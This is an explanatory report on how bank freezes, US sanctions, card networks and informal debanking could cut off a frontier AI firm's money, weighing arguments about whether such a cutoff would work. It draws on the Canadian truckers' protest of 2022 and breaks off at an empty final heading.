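# Bank account freezes, sanctions and payment cutoffs as control over firms

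## How a company's money can be cut off

A financial cutoff is any measure that stops a firm from holding, receiving or sending money. Governments impose the best-known cutoffs, but banks and card networks can impose them too. The US Treasury ran sanctions against Great Britain before the War of 1812, according to *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (OFAC, 2026), and in 1940 it took charge of a new office meant to keep Nazi Germany from seizing the foreign exchange and securities of occupied countries. That office's successor, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction. OFAC now administers dozens of sanctions programs, whose targets include terrorists, drug traffickers and whole governments.

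A government could in principle use the same tools against a frontier AI firm, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Such a firm has large, regular bills for engineers and for compute, the chips and data-center time it needs to train and run its models. A government that stopped those payments might halt the firm's work without physically interfering with its computers. How easily it could do so depends on which companies handle the firm's payments and whether the government can command them.

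### Two payments out and one payment in

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Launches FedNow* describes three steps in an electronic payment. The payer instructs their bank, the payer's and recipient's banks exchange the payment details through a clearing service, and then the money moves between the banks, which is called settlement. Any company that handles one of these steps can in principle refuse to do so.

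When a US AI firm pays its monthly payroll by direct deposit, the money moves over the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which carries batches of mostly small payments between bank accounts. According to Nacha, which writes the network's rules, the firm sends its bank a file before payday with each employee's account details, the amount and the pay date. The bank combines that file with those of other employers and passes it to one of two operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House. The operator sorts the payments and sends each to the employee's bank, which credits the account. Nacha estimates that 80 percent of ACH payments settle within one banking day.

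The banks at both ends of a payroll transfer must check for sanctioned parties. US bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the regulators. Under FFIEC's *Automated Clearing House Transactions*, the firm's bank must verify that the employer is not a "blocked" party, one whose property US law requires others to freeze. The employee's bank must verify the same about the employee, and each bank relies on the other to have done its check. The firm's bank can hold up everyone's wages by refusing one file, while an employee's bank can hold up only that person's. A clearing operator could also reject the file, which would prevent a willing bank from paying by that route.

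US payroll funded from abroad still passes through US banks. The wages travel as international ACH entries, which carry the names and addresses of payer and payee, and the employee's US bank remains responsible for sanctions compliance. When a US firm pays staff overseas, the FFIEC tells the firm's bank not to rely on the foreign bank's screening.

The cloud computing bill is a single large payment that a firm would normally send by wire. FFIEC's *Funds Transfers* describes two main US systems for this. The Federal Reserve Banks operate Fedwire, which moves money from one bank's account at the Federal Reserve to another's. A Fedwire payment is final and irrevocable once the Federal Reserve credits or notifies the receiving bank, so anyone who wants to stop it has to act before then. CHIPS, a private system owned by banks, also handles transfers between banks and settles many of the dollar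 payments that arise from international trade. SWIFT, which news reports on sanctions often mention, carries payment messages but doesn't move the money.

If the AI firm and the cloud provider both bank in the United States, a payment goes from the firm's bank through Fedwire or CHIPS to the provider's bank. If either bank is foreign, the payment usually also passes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks so that they can pay in its currency. Banks that have no direct relationship settle this way, and for dollar payments the correspondents are generally American. An AI firm that moved its account from New York to Singapore would therefore probably still need a US bank to handle its dollar payments, and that bank would screen them. Since November 2009, SWIFT has required the messages behind such payments to name the original payer and the final recipient. Under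 the older format, a correspondent could handle a payment without learning whose it was.

Incoming payments pass through a different set of companies. When a customer subscribes to an AI service by card, the firm's payment page sends the card details to its card acquirer, the company that connects a merchant to the card networks. The acquirer passes the request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. That bank checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, then approves or declines the payment within seconds. Later the network calculates what each issuing bank owes and what each acquirer is due, the banks settle, and the acquirer credits the firm. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *How CAS Works* outlines the same route for card payments to US government agencies.

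An issuing bank that declines a payment stops only one customer, but an acquiring bank that drops a firm stops all the card payments it handled for that firm, and the firm cannot go directly to the card network instead. Herbst-Murphy (2013) explains in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* that Mastercard does not contract directly with merchants, although it legally could. It prefers to have a supervised bank take responsibility for each merchant, because merchants have less capital than banks and no comparable oversight. The acquiring bank answers to the network for its own compliance with network rules and for that of its agents, so a network that objects to a merchant can put pressure on the merchant's bank. In the year to mid-2012, Visa and Mastercard cards carried more than 80 percent of US general-purpose card spending. The figure is old, but it suggests that a firm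 refused by both networks would have little card business left.

### Who can order a cutoff, and on what proof

A company in these chains refuses a payment for one of four reasons: a government has ordered it to, a government has put the payer or recipient on a sanctions list, officials have made it clear that they want it to drop the customer, or the company itself no longer wants to deal with the customer.

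| Kind of cutoff | Who decides | Proof needed | Who must obey | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order to banks | A court, police force, prosecutor or minister, depending on the country | Anything from suspicion to a judge's finding | The banks that the order names or covers | Expiry, withdrawal, a court ruling, or forfeiture |
| US sanctions listing | OFAC, in some programs with the State Department | An official finding that the party meets the program's criteria | Everyone under US jurisdiction | Removal from the list; until then, licenses for particular dealings |
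| Informal pressure on banks | Officials, without a formal decision | None | Nobody, in law | Officials relent, or a bank stops listening |
| A private company's refusal | The bank, acquirer or card network | None beyond the terms of its contract | That company alone | The company relents, or the firm finds another |

The simplest way to cut off a company's money is for a government official to order its bank to freeze the account. How much evidence the official needs varies widely. A US prosecutor who wants to seize the money in an account generally needs a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. Emergency laws can remove the need for a judge's approval, as Canada's did in 2022.

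Most such orders are freezes, which leave the money in the owner's name but stop the owner from using it. A forfeiture passes ownership to the state. Blocking is the US term for freezing all of a listed party's property and banning dealings in it. The blocked party keeps title to the funds, but the bank must hold them in a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States and may make only the payments from it that OFAC authorizes. To take the money permanently, the US government would normally have to win a forfeiture case if the owner contested it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions programs, lets the president confiscate property only from foreigners involved in armed hostilities with the United States or an attack on it.

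A firm with payroll due on Friday cannot use the money whether it has been frozen or confiscated. The difference matters more over the following months, because the owner of a frozen account can still hope to get everything back, with interest, and so has a reason to negotiate. A government can also justify a freeze more easily on thin evidence, because officials can call it temporary however long it lasts.

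### Why a sanctions listing reaches further than a frozen account

OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, has thousands of names. OFAC can list a party for its conduct or for its status, such as a role in a particular government or a close family tie to a blocked person. Most sanctions programs also cover anyone whom a blocked person owns or controls, and anyone who gives a blocked person "material support". OFAC doesn't need a trial or court order to list a party. A listed party can petition for removal, which OFAC says may follow, for example, a change in behavior, a death, or the disappearance of the original grounds.

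The ban applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. Foreigners may not cause a US person to break it, and some face secondary sanctions, which are penalties for their own dealings with a listed party.

If a court orders one bank to freeze an AI firm's account, the firm may still have money at another bank. Its customers can pay into a new account, its landlord can wait for the rent, and its cloud provider can keep supplying compute on credit. A blocking sanctions listing would close all of these routes among US companies at once, because it bans dealings with the firm, not just dollar transfers. A US cloud provider could not sell the firm compute for euros or bitcoin, or even give it away, because providing a service counts as a dealing. American engineers could not keep working there,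 even unpaid. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) defines blocked property to include intangible and future interests, which is broad enough to cover a contract for next year's chips.

Suppliers have strong reasons to comply before anyone contacts them. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a listed party. As of January 2025, the maximum penalty under IEEPA was $377,700 per violation. According to OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), in June 2025 the office imposed a penalty of $215,988,868 on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm which had knowingly managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch and failed to comply with a subpoena. Most organizations use software to check customers and payments against the sanctions lists. They must report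 anything they block within ten business days.

OFAC can loosen the ban by issuing licenses. A general license permits a type of dealing for everyone who meets its conditions, and a specific license permits named parties to do a particular thing. OFAC could, for instance, let a cloud provider keep a listed firm's service running only for hospitals. Some of its other lists ban only certain activities, such as trading in a company's securities. It is harder to say whether OFAC could lawfully list an American AI company, because Congress wrote IEEPA for threats and property with a foreign connection.

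A listing also blocks some companies that are not themselves listed. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a firm is blocked if one or more blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. If one listed investor holds 30 percent of a company and another holds 20 percent, the company is blocked. If the only blocked owner holds 49 percent, the company is not blocked under this rule, even if that owner controls it. The same test applies at each level of ownership, so if a listed party owns half of a holding company that owns half of a subsidiary, both companies are blocked. If an AI firm's parent were listed, US persons would also have to treat the parent's majority-owned subsidiaries as blocked, including those abroad.

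The 50 percent line used to give businesses a fairly simple test, but it has become less simple. In March 2026 guidance, OFAC warned that transferring property on paper does not end a blocked party's interest if that party still controls or benefits from the property in practice. One of its examples is a sanctioned company whose owners reincorporated it under a new name, with new nominal owners, while the old business carried on. The law firm Davis Polk reads the guidance as eroding the 50 percent rule, since a company could now count as blocked because of a listed party's influence, even without majority ownership. OFAC describes the document as explanatory and without the force of law. Even so, a bank facing penalties on the scale of GVA's is likely to take the cautious reading, and a successor company that inherited a listed AI firm's staff and models would have trouble opening an account.

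### Pressure, and refusals that nobody ordered

Banks also drop customers whom no court or sanctions office has named. Federal examiners grade the banks they supervise, and for about three decades they could criticize a bank for "reputation risk", the chance that its dealings would damage its good name. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made it one of nine risk categories in 1995. An examiner who disapproved of a lawful business could cite reputation risk, and the bank could respond by dropping the business as a customer. The business would receive no order to challenge in court.

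The regulators have since rejected the practice. In April 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC issued a rule that forbids their staff to require, instruct or encourage a bank to close an account over a customer's political views or protected speech, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically disfavored. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026. In it, the agencies concede that their supervision had at times "reflected individual perspectives of agency staff" and report finding no evidence that policing reputation protected banks from losses (FDIC, 2026). OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) presents the rule partly as a response to an August 2025 executive order against "debanking", the closing of accounts on political or similar grounds. The Federal Reserve stopped examining for reputation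 risk in June 2025, but its own matching rule was still a proposal in April 2026 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026).

The rule gives an AI firm only limited protection. It restrains the staff of two agencies, so it does not cover a call to a bank from a senator or a White House aide. Examiners also keep their authority over credit and operational risk. If a bank lends heavily to an AI company with large losses, an examiner has a defensible reason to object, and an outsider would struggle to tell that objection from a political one.

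A bank, acquirer or card network can also cut off a company on its own initiative. Account agreements commonly let a bank close an account on notice without proving wrongdoing. The OCC reported in 2026 that the nine largest US banks had denied services over reputation risk. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* describes the agency's finding that the banks' policies disadvantaged numerous customers for their ideological views. The experts in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the report and regarded reputation risk as real. The OCC's findings and the experts' views could both be right. It is also hard to say how far the banks chose these policies themselves, because their supervisors had spent years telling them to worry about their reputations.

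When a private company refuses to serve a firm, other companies can still do so, and the harm depends on how many alternatives the firm has. The United States has thousands of banks, so a firm that loses its bank can apply to others. There are only two dominant card networks, Visa and Mastercard, and losing both would be much worse for a business built on card subscriptions, though large corporate customers could still pay by wire.

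### How cryptocurrency moves without a bank

Cryptocurrency removes the bank from payments by keeping the record of who owns what on many computers. A holder has a private key, a secret number that controls an address on that record. To pay someone, the holder uses the key to sign an instruction and sends the instruction to the network. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough funds, and add the transfer to the record. The payer is not a customer of any of the computers' operators, and if one operator leaves the transfer out, another can include it.

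How free the holder is from outside control depends on who has the key. In self-custody the holder keeps it, so a government has no company to send a freeze order to. A court can still order the holder to hand over the key and punish a refusal. An exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency, normally has the keys itself and records each customer's balance on its books, so it can freeze an account much as a bank can.

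Bitcoin and similar currencies have no issuer, but their prices can swing widely, which makes them awkward for a firm with a fixed payroll in dollars. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep the same value as a currency, usually the dollar. Its issuer is usually a company that keeps reserves to back it and promises to exchange it for ordinary money. The issuer can usually also freeze tokens at a particular address, including tokens in self-custody.

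Most of these shared records are public, so anyone can follow a payment from address to address, even without knowing who controls the addresses. A mixer pools cryptocurrency from many users and pays it out again, which makes it hard to link a deposit to a withdrawal. Mixing does not make a payment lawful, so a US cloud provider that knowingly took bitcoin from a listed AI firm would break the same ban as one that took a wire transfer.

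## Two views of whether a cutoff would stop an AI firm

Some writers expect a financial cutoff to cripple a frontier AI firm, because no useful bank would handle its money. Others give reasons to think that the firm could hold out, or that the government would harm itself so much that it would have to stop. Few of them wrote about this exact question. The best argument that a cutoff would work comes from a post about AI companies moving abroad, and the case for cryptocurrency as a way around a cutoff comes mostly from people who work with dissidents. Both arguments need some adapting to fit a large company with its offices in California.

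### Why a cutoff might be crippling

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* concerns a company that wants to move abroad to escape the US government's leverage. To become independent, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues that the president could easily prevent this. The part of its argument that deals with money has four premises:

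1. IEEPA lets the president freeze assets and stop transactions, provided that some foreign government, company or citizen has a stake in them. The president must cite an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and the loss of frontier AI to another country would probably qualify.
2. The president can do this without Congress. Nationalizing the company would be harder, because under existing precedent a president cannot seize private property unless Congress consents.
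3. US banks, investors and cloud providers would have to cut the company off, since violations are crimes that can lead to prison.
4. Any foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to avoid the company too, and that means essentially every major bank in the world.

Redwood Research concludes that an asset freeze would "likely be crippling". Even routine payments such as salaries would become extremely difficult.

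The premise about foreign banks matters most, because a company that lost only its US accounts could open accounts elsewhere. In *Resistance Money*, Bailey, Rettler and Warmke (2024) explain why the premise is plausible, although they are philosophers who favor bitcoin and dislike the power they describe. Nearly half of international trade involves dollars, though the United States accounts for only about 10 percent of that trade. The Treasury can threaten to shut a foreign bank out of the dollar system, and foreign banks typically comply.

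Losing US investors might be enough on its own to stop an AI firm. One reader of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that US venture capital investment reached $340 billion in 2025, about 60 percent of the world total. Europe's total was $58 billion.

Redwood Research mostly asks whether the company could stay competitive, not whether it could exist at all. This sets a fairly low bar for the government, because a firm could have enough money to keep running its existing models and still be unable to train new ones. Redwood allows that staff could probably still leave the country with their own savings, and that a company already far ahead of everyone else might keep its position.

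### A firm that stays in the United States

A firm that stays in the United States is in some ways easier to cut off than one that moves abroad, because US courts and police can reach its accounts, its executives and most of its suppliers. If the US government has blocked the firm, a bank in Frankfurt has the same reason to avoid it whether its head office is in San Francisco or Toronto.

The legal premise is weaker for a firm that stays in the United States. A move abroad would almost certainly involve deals with foreigners, which would give the president the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. A firm that pays Californian engineers from a New York bank account gives the president less basis for using the law, although it may have foreign shareholders and customers. Redwood Research does not think that the recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs weakens its case, because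 tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction, but that distinction doesn't address payments with no foreign party.

The president would probably also have less political support for acting against a firm that stays in the country and quarrels with one administration, because the firm would probably keep some allies in Congress. Redwood Research expects officials, Congress and most of the public to back measures against a leading AI company that leaves, which it compares to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

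The government's goal would also be different. The president can keep a company in the country by blocking only the transactions it needs to leave, and the company can keep working at home. But to make a domestic firm change its behavior, the president has to threaten to stop its work, which federal agencies may rely on.

### Money that no bank can block

Advocates of bitcoin agree with Redwood Research that banks obey governments, so they propose doing without banks. Gladstein (2025) makes this case on behalf of democracy activists in *Why Bitcoin Is Freedom Money*. A payer who holds bitcoin in self-custody can send it without anyone's approval. The recipient can save it, pay wages with it, spend it with merchants who accept it, or swap it for local cash. An organization that learns to do all this can keep operating after its government has closed its bank accounts. Gladstein, who works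 for the Human Rights Foundation, reports that rights groups from Nigeria to Hong Kong are turning to bitcoin to collect donations and run payroll.

One example is a software firm in Afghanistan run by Roya Mahboob, who began paying her employees in bitcoin in 2013. PayPal did not serve Afghans, and male relatives would take cash from the women who worked for her. The payments went through, but the value of the wages was unstable. A bitcoin rose from $50 to more than $1,000 within months, then fell below $200 as the largest exchange, Mt. Gox, collapsed. Mahboob stopped paying wages in bitcoin, though she later used it to fund underground schools for girls.

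Mahboob's employees had few other ways to receive money, but an AI firm's engineers could take other jobs that paid in dollars. If the firm were put on a sanctions list, its US cloud provider would also have to refuse payment in bitcoin as well as dollars.

The advocates themselves are careful about scale. Gladstein concedes that nearly all stablecoins are under central control and that issuers often freeze them. He dismisses the worry about criminals partly because it is "very hard to buy or sell very large amounts without a trace", which would be just as true for an AI firm. Bailey and colleagues do not think bitcoin can get large sums around US sanctions any time soon, because large trades move the price and anyone can follow a large sum through the public record. They estimate that a single order to sell $1.5 billion worth of bitcoin would have pushed the price down by 10 percent. They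 think bitcoin may one day be private enough, and trade in large enough volumes, for even governments to use it to evade sanctions. For now, the advocates have a good argument that a government can't easily stop one willing person from paying another, but that doesn't show that an AI lab could cover its costs this way.

### Judges who might stop the government

Civil liberties groups argue that the courts could stop a cutoff meant as punishment. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its speech, and the government must provide due process before it takes someone's property. If judges enforce these rules against the president, such a cutoff should not last.

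In 2026, the US government labeled the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the First Amendment does not permit this kind of coercion, and the ACLU and another group filed a brief asking an appeals court to stop it. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation and that the government had denied the company due process (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation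 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

The groups have an older precedent for an account freeze, which none of those measures involved. According to the ACLU's *KindHearts Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner et al*, OFAC froze a US charity's assets in February 2006 without notice or a hearing, on the ground that the charity was under investigation. In August 2009 a federal court ruled that the government needed a warrant based on probable cause. According to the ACLU's *Federal Court Finds Freezing Of Charity's Assets Unconstitutional*, the court also held that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by not telling the charity why it had frozen the assets.

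An AI firm's lawyers would cite both rulings, but the firm would also need money while it waited for a judge. The charity waited three and a half years. The AI company won a preliminary injunction in under four weeks, according to dates given by EFF and the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Although the company still had its bank accounts, the court found that the measures threatened to cripple it. The civil liberties groups are arguing about what the government may lawfully do. Concluding from their arguments that an AI firm would survive a freeze also requires assuming that a court would act before the firm ran out of cash and that the government would then obey.

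### Winning control of a weaker lab

Coercion might also ruin the thing the government wants. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues this in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The post assumes that a determined government can always find the legal power it needs, but argues that it can't make researchers stay or do their best work. A handful of them have knowledge that nobody has written down. Many are already rich, and California's lack of non-compete agreements leaves them free to join a rival. The leading models change places within weeks, so a lab that slows down soon stops being a frontier lab.

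jhallard imagines how this might happen, starting with a quarrel over contract terms. The government wants a model without the lab's usage restrictions and uses its contracting powers to get one. Within three months that model is no longer among the best. The government then demands the newest model, which refuses some military and surveillance requests because of how the lab trained it. After a legal fight, the lab has to produce a version that doesn't refuse. This takes twice as long as usual because staff have stopped working late and started writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably beginning with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend. Each departure forces a reorganization that slows everyone else.

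According to jhallard, frontier labs in early 2026 were valued at about 25 times their revenue and were far from making a profit. They had also committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars of compute, assuming they could easily raise more money. In the scenario, investors then notice the quarrel and the departures, and begin to worry that the government will take the lab's technology. Even though the government has not yet canceled a contract or seized any chips, the lab's valuation falls, which makes it harder to raise money, and the compute contracts begin to look unaffordable.

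This leads to what jhallard calls "the bailout trap". The lab's investors and suppliers include some of the companies that drive US economic growth, so the government decides it cannot let the lab fail. It guarantees the lab's loans and compute contracts. In return, it takes board seats and demands regular reports and more classified work. That work requires security clearances, which divide the staff. The lab slows to the pace of a defense contractor. Employees' shares lose their value, so those who came for the money leave as well, and customers switch to better models. The government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind, after paying to rescue it from a crisis the government started.

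The lab in this scenario gives in at each stage and then declines. The argument gives officials a reason not to begin, and the firm can warn them of the consequences, but it would not help the firm pay its bills. The financial part of the scenario even supports Redwood Research's view, because if nervous investors alone can put a lab's compute contracts in doubt, a real freeze would do so much faster.

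Among the government's tools, jhallard ranks money as the fastest but rarely the most powerful, because a lab's progress depends more on talent, speed and hardware than on cash. In jhallard's account, Meta spent heavily on star researchers and still did not catch up with the leading labs. However, this ranking concerns ways of giving a lab money, such as subsidies and loan guarantees. Taking money away could have a much larger effect, because a lab with none could not rent the chips it needs to compete.

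The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* does not include freezing a lab's accounts among the US government's tools. It expects control to grow in stages, from reporting and testing requirements, through conditions on access and release, to close integration with defense and intelligence work. The tools it lists include procurement and export controls, and it discusses money mainly in terms of a possible government shareholding. The article does support jhallard on the drawbacks. It warns that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Interference by Washington would also hurt the US industry as a whole, because the more it interferes with US models, the more attractive foreign customers will find Chinese open models, which they can run without anyone's permission.

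### If AI does the research

jhallard points out a weakness in the argument about researchers walking out. Labs are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, fewer people will be able to hurt a lab by leaving, and executives will hold more of the power. Governments have long experience of handling executives, whom they can replace, investigate or hold personally liable. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee automated research is more like an ordinary defense contractor. A government could wait for this change and then take control of a lab that was still at the frontier. But jhallard doesn't claim to know how far automation will go. The last 50 people at the lab might prove impossible to replace and keep their leverage indefinitely.

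On the other hand, a lab with 15 staff could pay them without a bank much more easily than a lab with several thousand could, and wealthy executives could afford to wait for their pay. This would help against an ordinary account freeze, but less against a blocking sanctions listing, which bans the work as well as the pay.

Replacing researchers with AI also saves a lab less money than it appears to, because the lab has to pay for the compute to run the AI. It then owes less to thousands of employees and more to a few large cloud companies, which the government can watch and threaten far more easily. A lab that owned its chips and had paid for its electricity in advance could last for some time on very little money. For a lab that rents its compute, automation probably makes a cutoff more effective. It also gives the government less to lose, since fewer researchers are left to quit in protest.

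### Where the two sides disagree

Redwood Research asks mainly whether the president could cut a company off, and jhallard asks what the government would have left afterwards. Both could be right. The real disagreements between those who expect a cutoff to work and those who don't are narrower:

1. Speed. A cutoff works only if it hurts the firm before the firm can find another way to pay or persuade a judge to intervene. Much depends on how long staff and suppliers would go unpaid.
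2. Legal power. Redwood Research relies on a broad reading of the foreign threat that IEEPA requires. Civil liberties groups rely on constitutional rights that would limit the president even if the statute applied.
3. Obedience without an order. Bailey and colleagues expect banks to drop unpopular customers whenever officials lean on them, because banks fear fines and bad publicity. A firm that wants to hold out needs at least one capable bank to refuse.
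4. The capacity of cryptocurrency. Its advocates accept that very large sums are hard to move unnoticed. It is less clear how much of an AI firm's spending could go this way, and which of its suppliers would accept it.
5. Foreign banks. Redwood Research counts out every major one. Another reader of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* replied that US sanctions on European officials and on judges of the International Criminal Court are pushing the European Union toward digital independence, perhaps within two or three years. Bailey and colleagues note that both China and Europe have built payment systems outside SWIFT. A firm could use one of these only to pay suppliers who were willing to be on it.
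6. The cost to the state. Redwood Research expects Washington to put up with tension with close allies to keep a leading AI company at home. In jhallard's view the damage would spread to every US lab, because investors who saw the government squeeze one would worry about the rest. There may be a slower cost as well. Bailey and colleagues quote a 2016 warning from Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, that the more the United States makes use of the dollar depend on its foreign policy, the greater the risk that other countries will turn to other currencies.

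## How fast a freeze works: Canada in 2022 and Apple Daily in 2021

In June 2021 the Hong Kong authorities froze accounts belonging to Apple Daily, a newspaper critical of the government, and it closed a week later. In February 2022 the Canadian government had banks freeze the accounts of people taking part in a truckers' protest. That protest also ended within a week, although the police probably did more to end it than the freezes did.

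### Canada, February 14 to 24, 2022

For about three weeks in January and February 2022, protesters filled downtown Ottawa, many in large trucks that blocked the streets around Parliament Hill. Others blocked border crossings to the United States. According to Bronskill (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies*, many had come to oppose COVID-19 restrictions, but the protest also attracted people with other grievances against then prime minister Justin Trudeau.

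The protesters were having trouble getting money before the federal government acted. The crowdfunding site GoFundMe closed their main appeal in early February, after it had raised about C$10 million and paid out about C$1 million. Supporters moved to another site, GiveSendGo. On February 10 the Ontario government used ordinary criminal law to get a court order barring anyone from distributing the donations collected there.

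On February 14, 2022, Canada's federal government invoked the Emergencies Act, which had replaced the War Measures Act in 1988 and had never been used. Finance Minister Chrystia Freeland announced the financial measures before the government published their text. The Logic's *Feds announced crackdown on blockade financing without the measures* quotes Freeland as saying that a bank could now freeze an account immediately "without a court order". The power also covered personal accounts.

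The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) came into force the next day. It required banks, credit unions, insurers, securities dealers, crowdfunding sites and payment companies to stop dealing with the property of any "designated person" and to stop providing that person with financial services. They also had to keep checking whether they held such property. If they had reason to believe they did, they had to report it without delay, along with any related transactions, to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, or to the Canadian intelligence service.

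The Order defined a designated person as anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in an activity that the emergency regulations prohibited, without naming anyone. A US bank can compare a customer's name with OFAC's list, but a Canadian bank had to work out from this definition which customers had become designated and whether they still were.

The Order let federal and provincial bodies pass information to financial companies, and the RCMP used this power to give them names. In May 2022, Isabelle Jacques, an assistant deputy minister of finance, told members of parliament and senators that most freezes followed information from the RCMP, though some banks also froze accounts after finding suspicious transactions themselves (Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency, *DEDC Committee Meeting*, 2022). She said that the government never told a bank to freeze a particular account.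 The RCMP denied ever giving banks a list of donors.

The banks had little reason to resist, because the Order protected them from civil suits for complying with it. Freezing too many accounts was therefore less risky for a bank than freezing too few.

On Thursday, February 17, two days after the Order took effect, Freeland said the freezes had begun. Reevely (2022), in *‘We now have the tools to follow the money’*, reports that she refused to say how many accounts the banks had frozen, because the police were preparing to break up the protest in Ottawa. The police moved in the next morning and had cleared the streets around Parliament by the end of the weekend.

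The banks began to release accounts on Monday, February 21, after the RCMP sent them updated information. The government revoked the Order on February 23, and by the next day the banks had released every account they had frozen under it. Bankers told the House of Commons finance committee that they had acted quickly once the RCMP said the people it had named were no longer breaking the rules. Some accounts stayed frozen under separate court orders.

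Jacques said about 280 financial products were frozen, including checking and savings accounts, credit cards and lines of credit. They came to about C$8 million, of which C$3.8 million was at a single payment company. The rest averages roughly C$15,000 per product, about what one would expect if most belonged to individuals and small trucking businesses.

The Order also required crowdfunding sites and payment companies that held a designated person's property to register with FINTRAC, the Canadian agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions. Registration normally takes about 30 days, so FINTRAC had registered no companies when the government revoked the Order. The banks could act within two days because they already had compliance staff and customer records and were used to working with the police.

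### How much the freeze contributed

Jacques told the committee that the measures were meant to cut off money for illegal activity and to discourage people from taking part. GoFundMe and the Ontario court had already stopped most of the donations when the Order came into force, so the first aim was well advanced. The effect on participation is harder to judge. Police had reopened the busiest blocked crossing, the Ambassador Bridge at Windsor, on February 13, the day before the proclamation. The blockade at Coutts, in Alberta, broke up within about a day of the proclamation, after police arrests there and before Freeland had announced any freezes. In Ottawa, the first freezes came only a day or so before a very large police operation.

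Paul Rouleau, a judge of the Court of Appeal for Ontario, led the public inquiry that the law required, the Public Order Emergency Commission. In its *Final Report*, published on February 17, 2023, he accepted that the freezes, and the fear of them, had helped persuade protesters to leave. This seems reasonable, since a trucker who cannot buy fuel or make a loan payment has a strong reason to go home. But the inquiry could not compare Ottawa with a similar protest where the banks had done nothing, and many of the truckers would presumably have left once the police arrived.

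Rouleau also criticized the lack of any clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen after they had stopped protesting. Under the Order, a person who went home was no longer designated, and the bank had to resume service. But the bank first had to find out that the person had gone home, and it generally waited for the RCMP to say so.

The freezes also affected people who were not at the protest. According to testimony on openparliament.ca (2022), a bank that freezes a joint account typically freezes all of it, so a protester's spouse could lose access to the household's money. The Order contained no humanitarian exceptions. The banks asked the Department of Finance about adding them, and the department was still considering the request when the government revoked the Order. If a government froze the personal accounts of an AI firm's executives, their families could also lose access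 to their money, and the executives might give in sooner than the firm would.

### The protesters' bitcoin

The protesters also had a fund that did not depend on a bank. Supporters began collecting bitcoin a few days before GoFundMe froze its page. By the morning of February 8, as Fortune (2022) reported, 4,396 contributors had given about 12.5 bitcoin, worth roughly $544,000. Jesse Powell, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, gave about $43,600 of that, or 8 percent. The organizers planned to hold the money in a multi-signature wallet, which needs two or more private keys to make a payment.

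The appeal collected about 21 bitcoin, worth a little over C$1 million. Volunteers handed around two-thirds of it to truckers in Ottawa in person, in portions worth about C$8,000 each, around the time the banks were freezing their first accounts. Only about a tenth of the money raised on GoFundMe got through.

The Order applied to virtual currency, but only when a company handled it. Its list of businesses that had to freeze property included crowdfunding sites and exchanges, but not people who held their own private keys. Giving money to the protesters was still illegal under the emergency regulations, so a volunteer who handed over bitcoin was taking a legal risk, but no bank or payment company could refuse the transfer.

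The authorities had more success with the bitcoin that the organizers had not yet given out. On February 17 Ottawa residents who were suing the protest's organizers won an injunction from an Ontario court that froze the organizers' assets, including their cryptocurrency. The organizers were known by name, lived in Canada and could be jailed for defying the injunction, so most of the remaining bitcoin ended up under the court's control. Although a multi-signature wallet protects donors against one dishonest organizer, a judge can still order all the keyholders to cooperate.

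The RCMP sent exchanges a list of addresses connected with the protest, 253 by its own count. Truckers who had received bitcoin therefore risked losing access to the money if they tried to sell the coins for dollars at a Canadian exchange. It is unclear how much they managed to spend.

The episode partly supports both sides of the argument about cryptocurrency. The money reached most of the people it was for during a national emergency, after banks and crowdfunding sites had stopped serving them. But the whole fund was worth about what a few senior engineers earn in a year, and the recipients could wait weeks or months to convert it to dollars, which a company with bills due cannot do.

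### What the courts said, two and four years later

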